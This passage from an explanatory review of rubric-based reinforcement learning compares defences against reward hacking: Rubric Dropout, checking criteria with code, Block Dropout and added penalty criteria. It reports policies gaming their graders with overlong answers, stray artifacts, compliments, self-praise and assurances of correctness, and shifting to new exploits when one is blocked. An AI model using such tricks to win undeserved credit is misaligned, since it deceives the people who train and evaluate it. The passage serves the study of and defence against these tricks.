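| About 50% of criteria hidden | 30.1% | 38.4 | 57.4% | 29.5 |

Dropout helped much more in science than in medicine, and a large gap remained in both. Dropout mostly slowed the decline. In science, Sonnet's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden and 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks with and without dropout were close, at 31.5% and 31.2% in medicine and 69.8% and 67.5% in science. A developer who could stop each run at its peak would gain little from dropout in medicine, but finding the peak requires an outside judge or another reliable signal.

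Nearly every result comes from one run, and the gain in the one repeated configuration disappeared the second time. With Qwen3-4B in medicine, hiding half the criteria raised Sonnet's score from 23.2% to 26.2%, the largest medical gain in the paper, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1%. The ordering of dropout rates is also uncertain. With the 8B model in medicine, rates from 20% to 50% scored between 28.5% and 30.1%, while 60% scored 27.7%, below training on the full rubric. The science results are more convincing because dropout improved Sonnet's score at all three model sizes tested.

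The method adds no grading requests, because GPT-4o-mini already graded the whole rubric in one request and the program ignored some of the verdicts. The reward on the full training rubric barely changed (97.6% instead of 98.0% in medicine). A less visible drawback is that a vital criterion sometimes doesn't count. At half the steps, an answer that never warns about ibuprofen and bleeding might lose nothing for the omission. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting such criteria from dropout but haven't tested this.

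Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because when one is hidden, the other still rewards the same trick. With half the criteria hidden independently, both members of a pair are hidden only about a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across both subjects and all three model sizes. However, the 2.8-point figure comes from the later pair of Qwen3-4B runs in medicine. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

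Rubric Dropout mainly addresses grader error. With half the criteria hidden, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Sonnet rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. It can't add criteria that the rubric lacks, but it may limit the damage from those gaps if the policy commits less to a single template. Sonnet's benchmark scores offer some support for this, because the benchmarks use different criteria from the training rubrics, but no judge in the study compared whole answers without a rubric.

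### Checking some criteria with code

A program can check some criteria more reliably than a language model, even when the task has no single right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* separates these criteria from the rest. For each one, a language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a list, and code compares it with the correct value. A language model judges the remaining criteria. In a medical rubric, code could compare a recommended dose with the permitted maximum, but it couldn't decide whether a warning is clear enough for a worried relative.

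The system doesn't show the correct value to the model that extracts the value from an answer, because the model might copy it instead of reading the answer. It also hides the tasks' images from the grader so that the grader can't work out the answer itself. About 61% of the criteria in the grader's training data were suitable for checking with code.

The paper tested the grader on ordinary answers and on deliberately faulty ones. This table shows how often it graded ordinary answers correctly and how often it gave undeserved credit to two kinds of faulty answer:

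| Grading method | Ordinary answers, correct | No final answer, wrongly credited | Adversarial answer, wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with correct values and images hidden | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Code, with everything visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The three methods are similarly accurate on ordinary answers and differ only on faulty ones. Checking with code helps only if the correct value stays hidden. Even then, adversarial answers earned undeserved credit 18% of the time, because the code can be no more reliable than the model that supplies its input. On the criteria checked by code alone, the rate was 21.4%.

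This method addresses grader error on checkable criteria but does not fix gaps in the rubric. According to the paper, the quality of the generated rubrics remains a bottleneck. The tests used visual questions, many of which have a definite final answer, so code could probably check a smaller share of the criteria for medical advice or essays.

### Adding criteria against known tricks

Another option is to keep the existing criteria and add a few that penalise tricks the developer has already seen. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *AdvancedIF*, when they trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Without the added criteria, the model produced stray artifacts or overlong answers that misled the grader. Moonshot's rules against compliments and self-praise serve the same purpose.

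The full training method raised the model's score on the AdvancedIF benchmark by 6.7 points, but it also included a trained rubric generator and a grader fine-tuned on human verdicts, so the gain can't be credited to the extra criteria. The evidence for the criteria's effect on hacking is qualitative. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides more direct evidence, since its medical policy lost less when the rubric included one general criterion about relevance and scope.

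Extra criteria can address both gaps in the rubric and mistakes by the grader. For example, a rule against irrelevant material fills a gap in a rubric that only rewards additions, and a rule against assurances of correctness can offset a grader's tendency to believe them. But the same fallible grader usually applies the new rule, and the developer has to know about the trick beforehand. Code can enforce the rule more reliably when the trick has a simple form, such as excessive length.

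Blocking a known trick may also just lead the policy to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their maths runs with a program that rejected any answer containing one chosen pattern, which is stricter than a rubric penalty. The policy still exploited the grader in all four. In two of the runs, the program blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern didn't spread because the grader accepted it only slightly more often than the policy's average answer. A developer who adds a rule against one trick would therefore benefit from measuring the remaining ones again before restarting training.
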